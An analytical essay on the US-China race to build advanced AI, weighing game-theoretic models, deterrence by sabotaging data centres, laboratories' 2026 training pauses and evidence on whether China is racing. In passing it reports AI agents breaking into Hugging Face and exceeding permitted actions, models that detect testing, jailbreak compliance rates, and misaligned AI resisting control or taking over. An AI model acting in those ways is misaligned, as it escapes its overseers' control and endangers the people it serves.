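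In the first case of the two-country example, both countries race whatever they expect of each other. In the stag hunt, expectations matter a great deal, because a country should hold back only if it is at least 77% sure that its rival will too. A speech that lowers this confidence from 80% to 70% can start a race, even though the technology and both sides' real intentions haven't changed. The rival may then race in response, which will make the speaker seem to have been right.

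Race framing can also change what people want. If politicians persuade the public that a rival's victory would mean permanent subjection, they raise what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, which gives developers more reason to skimp on safety. Promising the winner enormous rewards has a similar effect.

Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* warns that China might act pre-emptively if it took the threat of Western domination through AI seriously. Rendall and colleagues think that China may feel compelled to race if the story of an arms race takes hold, whatever China is doing now. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, large technology companies promote the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. Grace complains that talk of an arms race strengthens the story that researchers and investors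 need in order to pursue their own interests.

It is hard to tell how much race rhetoric matters, because people tend to use it when competition is also increasing. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledge that the rhetoric partly reflects real changes, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing ambitions for global leadership. If a rival is racing, saying so is useful, because a country in the stag hunt that mistakenly trusts its rival gets 13, the worst result in the table apart from catastrophe.

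### Losing, war and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race, and the simplest is defeat. At most one country can win, and an American government that starts a race cannot be sure of winning it. In the first case of the example, two racing countries each have only a 40% chance of winning. With the higher risks, each has a 25% chance of winning, and the chance of catastrophe is 50%. A government that provokes a rival that was not racing may therefore make its own defeat more likely.

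War could come about in several ways. AI would speed up military decisions, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker state that was losing ground might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions. A secret cyberattack could also leave one side weaker than it knew, so both might enter a confrontation expecting to win.

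A government might also attack to stop its rival from getting too far ahead. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt this, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw its rival's AI improving itself rapidly. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its disputed status already raises fears of war.

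Loss of control differs from defeat and war because both countries would suffer it together. A race leaves less time for research on misalignment and diverts money and people from it. It also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for outsiders to notice mistakes and for the two countries to work together on safety. Even developers who mean to be responsible will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries. Several were run by people who dismissed safety concerns, though not all 72 projects had a realistic chance of building AGI.

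Protecting against one of these dangers can make another worse. Secrecy helps a country keep its lead, but it also leaves its rival uncertain, and a frightened rival may prepare to attack. The reasons for wanting a lead despite these dangers are part of the national-security case.

### Can competition reward safety?

Racing rewards carelessness only if careless developers are faster. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, suggested that teams may have to be safe in some respects to be effective in the real world. A company selling an AI agent that deletes its customers' files will lose business to a more careful one. Abraham and colleagues accept that acceleration could cause small accidents and a public backlash that slows a country down. If this happened often enough, accelerating would no longer give a country an advantage.

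This works best for faults that customers notice. An AI system that behaved well in ordinary use, but would resist control once it became more capable, might sell just as well as a safe one. Testing may not reveal the difference, because today's leading systems can often tell when someone is testing them. Each customer also bears only a tiny share of the risk of extinction, so few will pay much extra to reduce it. The market may therefore produce very reliable products without making catastrophe much less likely.

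Governments could strengthen the reward for meeting common standards. In a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" in which leading states and companies enforce such standards. Companies would join because governments would pay more for products that met the standards, and those that didn't might lose access to profitable markets. They mainly want to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, which wouldn't by itself stop a misaligned system. But the same rewards could encourage companies to pass safety tests, if members agreed on which tests mattered.

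*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes opposing views on speed. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI when nobody knows how far rivals have got. A faster and more open race might shorten that period and make war by miscalculation less likely. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is the problem, because competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument is about war between states, so even if she is right, a faster race could still increase the danger of losing control of AI. Her argument also depends on the race being open, and racing countries have strong reasons to keep secrets.

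Rivals can share safety research even while they compete. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rival to lose control of superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the two-country example, a rival's win is worth 20 and catastrophe is worth nothing, so a country gains by making its rival's AI safer.

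But safer AI can also make racing more tempting. Suppose shared research lowers the risks in the example from 0.35 to 0.1 and from 0.5 to 0.2. Two countries that were already racing are better off, at 48 each instead of 30. But two countries that had been holding back, at 70 each, now both have a reason to race, and they end up at 48 each with a one-in-five chance of catastrophe.

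## What is the national-security case for staying ahead?

If several states could build superintelligence, the others could continue after one stopped, and whoever finishes first may be able to dictate to everyone else. People who make the national-security case therefore conclude that democracies should keep a lead over authoritarian states, above all China, and use it to make the technology safe and to negotiate. Some of them, such as Dario Amodei, also take the risk of extinction seriously.

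### A rival with superintelligence

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case starkly in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival would be at stake. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject this view, which they say assumes that somebody can build AGI soon, that controlling it while rivals don't would bring a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's safety depends on who gets that advantage, and that some other state is racing or soon will be.

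The case depends mostly on the second assumption. AGI could do most or all human work, and large numbers of copies working together could greatly speed up research and economic growth. A country with far better technology and a far larger economy could then build far stronger armed forces. As Rendall and colleagues report, some analysts fear that such a country could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The rival's nuclear weapons would then no longer protect it. An authoritarian winner might abolish free elections everywhere and stay in power for good. A government can fear being at a hostile state's mercy without deciding how such a tyranny compares morally with extinction.

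Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, makes a case that assumes less than this. It describes a continuing contest for advantage and rejects the idea of a finish line. Anthropic argues that an army could field a new AI capability, such as drone-swarm control, within weeks. It adds that the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate unmanned vehicles.

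Anthropic's best example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic gave selected partners access in April 2026, and Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone repaired the flaws.

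The example is persuasive because it doesn't depend on superintelligence and it shows that a lead of a few months can matter. But it describes a temporary advantage in hacking, which is far less than world domination. Anthropic also competes with Chinese companies, so the restrictions it recommends would help its business.

### If only one side stops

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the racing view as a prisoner's dilemma, like the first case in the two-country example. A country that stops alone gets the worst result and still does not prevent superintelligence.

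In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If careful developers withdraw, less careful ones take the lead. Anthropic says only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. When an American government centre tested models using a common technique for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese laboratories also often publish their models for anyone to download, which lets users remove the safeguards.

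These figures are about misuse. A model that refuses to help with a biological weapon may still be misaligned, and an American company's agents broke into Hugging Face. There is fairly good evidence that American laboratories are better at preventing misuse, but it does not show that they are better at keeping control of a superintelligence.

Supporters of racing also argue that researchers need powerful models to learn how to make them safe. Results from weak models may not apply to stronger ones, which could also do some of the research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that slowing down in 2023 to study misalignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are good enough to learn from, so extra time to study them is now worth having. If he is right, the best plan may be to reach the frontier first and slow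 down there, which only a country with a lead can do safely.

### A lead as time for safety

A country that is two years ahead in AI can spend six months on safety and still lead by eighteen months, but a one-month lead doesn't leave time for that. Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies would release models sooner and with less testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

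Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model supports this argument up to a point. In the model, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead divided by its enmity. With an enmity of 0.5, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 raises that limit from 0.4 to 0.6. But if politicians win support for the policies that widen the lead by persuading everyone that the rival is a monster, enmity may rise too. If it reaches 0.75, the limit falls back to 0.4, which cancels the gain from the larger lead.

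A country can gain a lead by developing AI faster, which uses up the time it wanted for safety, or by slowing its rival down. Amodei favours the second method. The Indian Express, in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, reports that he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to stop unauthorised distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. In his September essay, he also asks companies in democratic countries to accept outside evaluators and agree on limits to the rate of progress, and asks governments to seek coordination with authoritarian states. The restrictions on China are meant to let democratic countries slow down without losing their lead.

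Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and expects them to go best while the United States has a large lead. The coalition of democracies that Amodei proposed in "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) is a more ambitious version of this strategy. A government has little reason to accept limits while it expects to win, but it may agree to limits on both sides once it expects to lose, especially if it gets cheap medicine and economic growth in return.

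A country that is behind may see this differently, because an agreement that slows everyone down also preserves the leader's advantage. It may prefer to catch up before it signs anything. China's state-backed Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook" for holding back Chinese AI, as Chen reports in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*. The editorial shows how easily a call for safety can be dismissed as a trick when it is attached to new restrictions, though one hostile editorial doesn't show how the Chinese government will negotiate.

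People can support the restrictions without the hostile language. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of AI companies, agrees with Amodei about export controls, but in *On The Adolescence of Technology* he doubts that "an aggressively adversarial framing" will lead to good outcomes. A government could keep chips from China to gain more time for safety, and say so. Beijing might not believe the explanation, but it would have less reason to think that the United States meant to dominate it.

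### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose deterrence as another way, besides staying ahead, to prevent a rival from using superintelligence to take over. If one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and go on to attack the power supply or bomb the data centres. Because all the states know this, the threat should deter them from trying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

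Deterring rivals by threatening sabotage has an advantage over racing them, because a country that is behind doesn't have to catch up. Wrecking a data centre is easier than building a better model. The threat might also stop a government from taking reckless risks with misalignment, since an AI that escaped control in one country would endanger the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, accept that carefully designed deterrence might be part of the alternative.

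The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak, though. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after a visible attack, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. A state must therefore decide how much progress justifies sabotage, and nobody has agreed on a threshold. Ordinary commercial training could be mistaken for a bid for dominance. If an intelligence explosion took only weeks, a government that waited for clear proof might act too late, so it would have a reason to strike early on poor evidence.

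A government also has to know what its rival is doing. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). This is a sensible precaution, but it also makes it harder for a foreign government to tell whether the models are a threat. Sabotage may not work for long either. A company can keep copies of a model in several places, and if research reduces the computing power needed for training, the company will need fewer of the large data centres that an enemy can find.

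Finally, the threat has to be believable. A Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Texas could start a nuclear war, so an American president might doubt that China would launch one. The threat of a cyberattack is more believable, but an attack might delay the project by only a few weeks.

Deterrence is also hard to reconcile with the aim of a commanding lead. If rivals attack whenever a country comes close to dominance, it can stay slightly ahead but can't safely get far enough ahead to win. A 12- to 24-month lead might itself provoke sabotage.

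### Is the prize worth the race?

Katzke and Futerman argue against the national-security case using its own premises about military advantage and survival. If those premises are true, they argue, a race increases the risk of war between great powers, losing control of the AI and undermining liberal democracy.

The more powerful superintelligence is, the worse all three problems become. If it could disarm China, China has a strong reason to act before it is built. A system that could defeat the Chinese army could presumably defeat the American one too if its makers failed to control it. And if no foreign state could resist the people who command it, courts and voters at home might not be able to either. Anyone who answers these points by arguing that superintelligence would be less dangerous also weakens the case for racing to build it.

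This is a strong argument against a race that ignores safety and treats the rival as passive. By itself, it doesn't show that a country should stop racing, because its premises also make losing terrible. That conclusion also requires cooperation to be achievable in this trust dilemma, and Katzke and Futerman claim that it is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argues from self-interest, for a moratorium on superintelligence. A government that can't check what its rival is doing may accept all of this and still feel safer racing.

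Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing costs more than its supporters admit. They list five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- a misaligned AGI takes over
- a person or group uses an obedient AGI to take over
- a state starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI
- repeated disruptions wear society down until it collapses
- competition leads people to hand more and more decisions to AI systems until humans no longer have control.

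These dangers rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the rest. If each had, for illustration, an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. They can also arise long after the first AGI. A country that won the race by cutting corners would have to keep later systems under control too, perhaps with researchers who had fallen far behind.

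The total risk matters less to a government's choice than how much its own racing adds. If China would race anyway, Americans would face most of these dangers whether or not the United States raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they argue that such certainty is implausible and that a country's own conduct influences its opponent's. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on what China is doing.

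They also doubt that winning would bring domination. Rendall and colleagues note that spies might soon steal whatever gave the winner its advantage. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Countries also need factories, energy, engineers, minerals and allies, and China is strong in several of these. He also questions whether the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of that irrelevant.

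Doubts that AI would let anyone dominate the world reduce both the fear of losing the race and the hope of winning it, but they are a better answer to Aschenbrenner than to Anthropic. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a race as a contest for a decisive advantage, and deliberately exclude people who only expect AI to bring useful advantages over competitors. Anthropic's worries about hacking, drones and the export of surveillance technology would remain even if nobody could take over the world. These worries justify some effort to stay ahead, but hardly a large increase in the risk of extinction.

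### A dictator at home

Anthropic fears AI in the hands of the Chinese Communist Party because it removes a dictator's need for human enforcers. That would help a dictator anywhere, including in the United States, though supporters of an American lead usually compare a Chinese dictatorship with an American democracy. An American president who wanted to ignore an election would need far fewer people to go along with it if he had AI systems that obeyed only him. The head of a company that controlled such systems might be able to take power without winning an election.

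AI executives have acknowledged this danger. Amodei's June 2026 essay treats the state as both a legitimate protector and a possible instrument of tyranny, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Sam Altman has written that no single country or laboratory should gain outsized power, as The Free Press Journal reports in *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. Altman's position is hard to reconcile with any country or laboratory racing for sole control of superintelligence.

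The United States starts with independent courts, a free press and competitive elections, so an American lead is probably less likely to end in tyranny than a Chinese one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a permanent tyranny follows 60% of Chinese victories and 10% of American ones. If each country is equally likely to win, the chance of tyranny is 35%. If racing harder raises the American chance of winning to 70%, the chance of tyranny falls to 25%.

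But a crash programme would concentrate power in a few hands and keep its work secret from most of the people who might object. If this raised the chance of tyranny after an American victory from 10% to 25%, the overall chance would be 35.5%, so the race would have achieved nothing. Even someone who cares only about preventing tyranny therefore has to consider how the United States would win. A lead that leaves many companies, public oversight and a working Congress in place is worth much more than one that depends on a secret project under the president.

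### Have the laboratories spent their lead on safety?

The claim that a lead improves safety is a prediction about how companies and governments will use the extra time. They could use it for testing or to get further ahead. The leading laboratories' actions in 2026 offer some evidence.

In February, Anthropic rewrote the policy that governs when it will hold back a dangerous model. It had previously promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The new version drops that promise when Anthropic doesn't have a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The policy applies the argument that a lead gives developers time for safety, and it shows the argument's weakness. Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with rivals that close can nearly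 always say that its lead isn't significant, however far behind China is.

The laboratories nevertheless slowed some of their work. In August, OpenAI announced that it had taken a two-week break from training meant to prepare its latest models for release, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work. It later said that the pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

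On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic would extend the delay if safety work was not going well enough by January.

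The research group Epoch AI estimates the average American lead at about seven months. The table compares that lead with the delays whose length is known and with two of Amodei's proposals.

| Step | Length | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause in August | 2 weeks | 7% |
| Anthropic's delay to its next model | At least 6 weeks | At least 20% |
| Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos | About 4 months | 57% |
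| Proposed legal wait before a new model helps build the next | 60 to 90 days | 28% to 42% |
| Extra time Amodei hopes to gain before AI becomes critically capable | 1 to 2 years | 171% to 343% |

These shares are upper limits on the loss from each step, because other work continues. For example, Anthropic continued smaller experiments during its six-week delay. The Mythos delay postponed a release but not training, so Anthropic could keep improving its models.

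The training pauses were much shorter than the lead over China, so no one had to give up first place. This gives some support to the claim that a lead leaves room for safety, but it doesn't show that the lead caused the pauses. OpenAI paused after incidents in which its agents went beyond what they were allowed to do, and it might have paused even with a Chinese company close behind. Anthropic wasn't responding to an incident, but it delayed even though American competitors were only months away. Both companies did more than protecting their lead required.

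Mythos is the clearest example of a company giving up part of its lead. Amodei wrote in October that by holding it back from February to June, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The sceptical Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes this remark but doubts the importance of the November delay. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the original training date, and the company released new products that same month, shortly before it sold shares to the public. Even so, the blogger believes that Anthropic postponed something, because its share prospectus had already mentioned the delay and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

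Individual companies decide whether to pause, and they mostly fear one another. If one company used the United States' lead over China to slow down for safety, it would fall behind its American competitors. Amodei's second step, coordination among companies in democratic countries, is meant to solve this, but he says some of the most useful forms are legally difficult and need government support. Without such coordination, a longer lead over China might do little except give American companies more room to race each other.

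*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's strategy of staying at the front so that its good practices spread to other companies. He argues that Anthropic's race to superintelligence encourages others to race too, and he considers even its best practices badly inadequate.

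The last row of the table shows the larger difficulty. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, but the whole American lead is seven months. If American laboratories worked at half speed for a year while Chinese ones kept their pace, they would lose six months of that lead. Amodei accepts, as Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down*, that the size of the lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. He has said the "toughest dilemma" of his plan is that China might not slow down too.

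If American AI companies slowed down, Chinese ones might slow down too, without meaning to. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese laboratories to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind a leader. They train on the outputs of American models, which is called distillation, copy methods that have already worked, and buy training data once it gets cheaper. It cites an estimate that the American advantage in computing power should by itself produce a 13-month lead, and that distillation cuts this roughly in half. If American companies released new models six months later, Chinese companies would have six months' less progress to copy, and the gap might hardly change.

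This is plausible, but the estimate rests on little evidence. Delaying releases also doesn't stop companies from building more dangerous models and using them internally. Limits on computing power or automated research would slow that work, and ChinaTalk expects such limits to use up much of the American lead, though probably not all of it. Even a 13-month lead would barely cover the shorter of the two periods Amodei hopes for. The United States could gain two years only if its lead were much longer or China also slowed down.

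## Is China racing to build superintelligence?

The Chinese government is probably not racing to build superintelligence, judging by the public evidence, though some Chinese companies have ambitions in that direction. This matters because supporters of an American race seldom say they would be happy to start one. According to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, they more often claim that China would race whatever the United States did, so trying diplomacy first would only waste time.

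China competes in AI, but a race to superintelligence is narrower than general AI competition. A government in such a race would probably make AGI or superintelligence a national goal and spend heavily on it specifically. It would also hide its progress and accept less safety in return for more speed. None of these signs is conclusive alone, since governments sometimes announce goals without funding them or fund projects in secret.

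### What China says it wants

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The following year Xi Jinping told officials at a study session to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies" (quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). Both statements are about leading in AI, which could mean using it to improve factories and weapons, not necessarily building superintelligence.

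China's later plans are more specific. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the fullest statement of national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Its aim is to get industries to use AI, mainly to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The five-year plan released in March 2026 does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The wording is cautious, but AGI is now in a national plan. The Chinese term also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less like an end point. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

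In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, 2025), Cambridge professor Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and independent researcher Kristy Loke say that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent. These advisers think today's methods are promising but probably won't be enough to reach it. Some leading Chinese scientists, including Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, think true AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. A government that listens to them has less reason to commit everything to ever larger language models.

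Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) lists Alibaba among the companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence, though the news report it cites says only that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI the primary objective. These ambitions matter because companies are also doing most of the racing in the United States, and a misaligned superintelligence would be no less dangerous if a company built it.

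### Money and computing power

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI. Transformer adds that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which any serious state-led attempt to build AGI by American methods would require.

Private spending is also much lower than in the United States. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. This comparison may overstate the difference, because Zhipu is a start-up and Alibaba can pay for research out of its other businesses. Still, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to create AGI, while Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products.

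It is less clear how far China has chosen this course. Chan attributes it both to government policy and to constraints on the industry. American export controls are one such constraint, and *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes companies adapting to them with permitted chips and with models that need less computing power. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says a strategy of spreading AI through the economy suits a country with strong industry and plenty of specialised data. Limited access to advanced chips may also have made that strategy more appealing. China's low spending is therefore good evidence of what it is doing now, but weaker evidence of what it would do with as many advanced chips as it wanted.

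The largest figure on the other side is 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) for AI and robotics. Amadori and colleagues describe this as a government investment, but the announcement they cite came from Bank of China, a state-owned commercial bank. Some of the money could go to a company making robotic arms for car factories, so we can't treat the total as spending on superintelligence. The figure does suggest that China could find very large sums quickly if its leaders changed their minds.

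### Secrecy and safety

Rendall and colleagues don't yet see the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have published some of the world's best open models, with the Chinese government's encouragement. The government would be unlikely to let companies give their work away if it expected a small lead to bring world domination.

Publishing makes more sense for a country that is behind, since it wins users abroad and gives away little that the leader doesn't already know. China might therefore become more secretive as it catches up. There are some signs that Beijing already treats its researchers' knowledge as a strategic asset. Amadori and colleagues cite a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. China also feared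 that the Americans would detain them as bargaining chips, which would be a reason to avoid travel even if they had no secrets.

The lack of public evidence of a secret Chinese superintelligence programme proves little, because a well-hidden one would leave none. But a project that needed a large share of China's scarce advanced chips would be hard to hide from the Chinese companies that wanted them, and foreign intelligence agencies would presumably be looking for it.

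Chinese companies' behaviour on AI safety does not match their government's statements. The State Council has been working towards an AI law since mid-2023, and a 2024 resolution by the party leadership proposed a system for overseeing AI security. In February 2025 Chinese experts, with government support, launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. That summer Premier Li Qiang announced an action plan calling for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke take these steps as evidence of real interest in cooperation. Yet few leading Chinese laboratories had published safety test results by 2025, and when the American government tested a DeepSeek model, a common trick nearly always got past the model's safeguards.

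Poor safety work doesn't by itself show that a company is trading safety for speed. A developer who thinks his models are harmless will test them less, even if he has no rivals. The teams in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model know the danger and accept it to win. A developer who doesn't believe in the danger may be just as likely to cause a disaster, but a promise of mutual restraint won't interest him until someone persuades him that the risk is real.

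The same four tests give a mixed result for the American government. Its 2025 AI Action Plan begins by declaring a race for global dominance. But Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said victory would mean a world running on American technology. The administration has also repeatedly loosened its controls on chip sales to China, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race. The leading American companies look much more like racers than either government does.

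### How close is China?

In August 2024, Grace Werner wrote in Palladium that China was about a year behind in the most advanced AI, judging by public benchmarks. Epoch AI more recently estimated the average lead at about seven months. This lead is the time between an American model reaching some level of performance and a Chinese model matching it. It doesn't measure what either side has built but not released, how many copies of a model each country could run, or how well its army could use them.

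A small gap doesn't show that China is racing, either. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a paper for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, describes a "rubber-band dynamic" in which open models regularly come close to the best ones within months. A country can stay close by copying, which costs much less than leading. If the leader stopped, the follower might not have the chips or the desire to continue at the same speed.

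Späth nevertheless thinks that AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, because the best models, computing power and talent are key to the struggle for global dominance. This is hard to reconcile with the rubber-band dynamic. If a rival can catch up in months, coming first brings only a few months' advantage, unless the leader uses that time to pull away for good or to stop others from copying. Späth accepts that rivals may not keep catching up so quickly, since companies are trying harder to protect their models.

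A better argument for worrying about China is that it could start racing later. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays, which did much to spread the idea of a race, discussed what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party mobilised. That forecast may still come true, and with a gap of only seven months, the United States might not have long to respond. In the stag hunt described earlier, a country should hold back only if it is at least 77% sure that its rival will too. An American official could be that confident about China's present programme and much less confident about the one it will have in 2029.

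### Who built the race story?

Ó hÉigeartaigh has studied race rhetoric since his 2018 paper with Stephen Cave. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which Amadori and colleagues quote at length, he argues that the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and he finds the stronger versions of the story almost exclusively in the West. He says the real race to AGI is among mostly American companies. Many people promoting the story stand to gain from it through investment, looser regulation or influence.

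He thinks it plausible that AI will at some point let whoever is ahead keep their advantage indefinitely. But he objects that Americans have attributed to China a plan to exploit this possibility when China's policies show no such plan.

In April 2026, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim followed this with *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper that takes a historical approach to technology companies as power brokers. Liu's summary in Transformer traces what executives, investors and policy institutes said about China in advertisements, testimony and policy papers, and compares this with the policies they wanted, the contracts they won and the officials they knew.

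On this account, American fears of losing an AI race date from China's 2017 plan. That year, according to a New Yorker report, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in government funding to compete. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. In an essay opposing safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI.

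In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress "establish and fund" a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The idea already had powerful support. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt had warned that America was unprepared for Chinese competition. After ChatGPT appeared, important Biden administration officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and give whoever had it first lasting dominance. Aschenbrenner's essays came out five months before the recommendation. Even so, Katzke and Futerman wrote in January 2025 that the proposal hadn't significantly influenced military or industrial policy, and that most American politicians still wanted a general technological lead. The commission's advice shows how some Americans saw the contest, but it isn't evidence that China had entered it.

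A history like this can show who told the race story and who profited from it, but not how much it changed policy. Companies would have asked for contracts and light regulation even without it. On a June 2026 Brookings podcast, *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, one speaker thought race talk in the United States was more an after-the-fact justification for most policies than the main reason for them. The speaker added that some people on both sides do see AI as a race.

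Commercial interest only partly explains the race framing. WIRED identified Jason Matheny, who once studied existential risk at Oxford, as one of the people central to the Biden administration's chip controls. Open Philanthropy, a foundation known for funding AI safety, also funded two of the institutes that shaped the administration's thinking. (It is also Transformer's main funder, as Liu discloses.) Some people took superintelligence seriously, concluded that it would be disastrous for China to build it first, and helped make the race official policy. The extinction-first view and the race framing therefore developed partly in the same institutions.

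The claim that Americans invented the race is therefore only partly right. China did announce that it wanted to lead the world in AI, but Americans supplied the belief that it was seeking superintelligence to dominate everyone else.

### Could race talk create the race?

Werner described in 2024 how the fiction might become true. The more the West presents AI as a contest that one side wins for good, the more China feels compelled to speed up, which in turn makes the West feel more justified. If Chinese leaders believed that falling behind meant permanent subjection, they would have to catch up or stop the leader, perhaps by cutting off the supply of chips from Taiwan. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" already under way, in which a cornered China looks for leverage over the United States, possibly including in the Taiwan Strait.

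However, Rhodium is describing a response to American technology controls. A country that can't buy advanced chips has a reason to make its own, even if nobody mentions a race. In May 2024 China announced a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry, the third such round in a decade, so Beijing evidently wanted its own chips before people in Washington were talking about AGI.

The most direct evidence of how American rhetoric affects the debate in China is an anecdote. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai in 2025 when the American AI action plan came out. One Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. One would expect harm from such rhetoric to begin this way, with cautious people losing arguments at home, but this is one person's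 remark.

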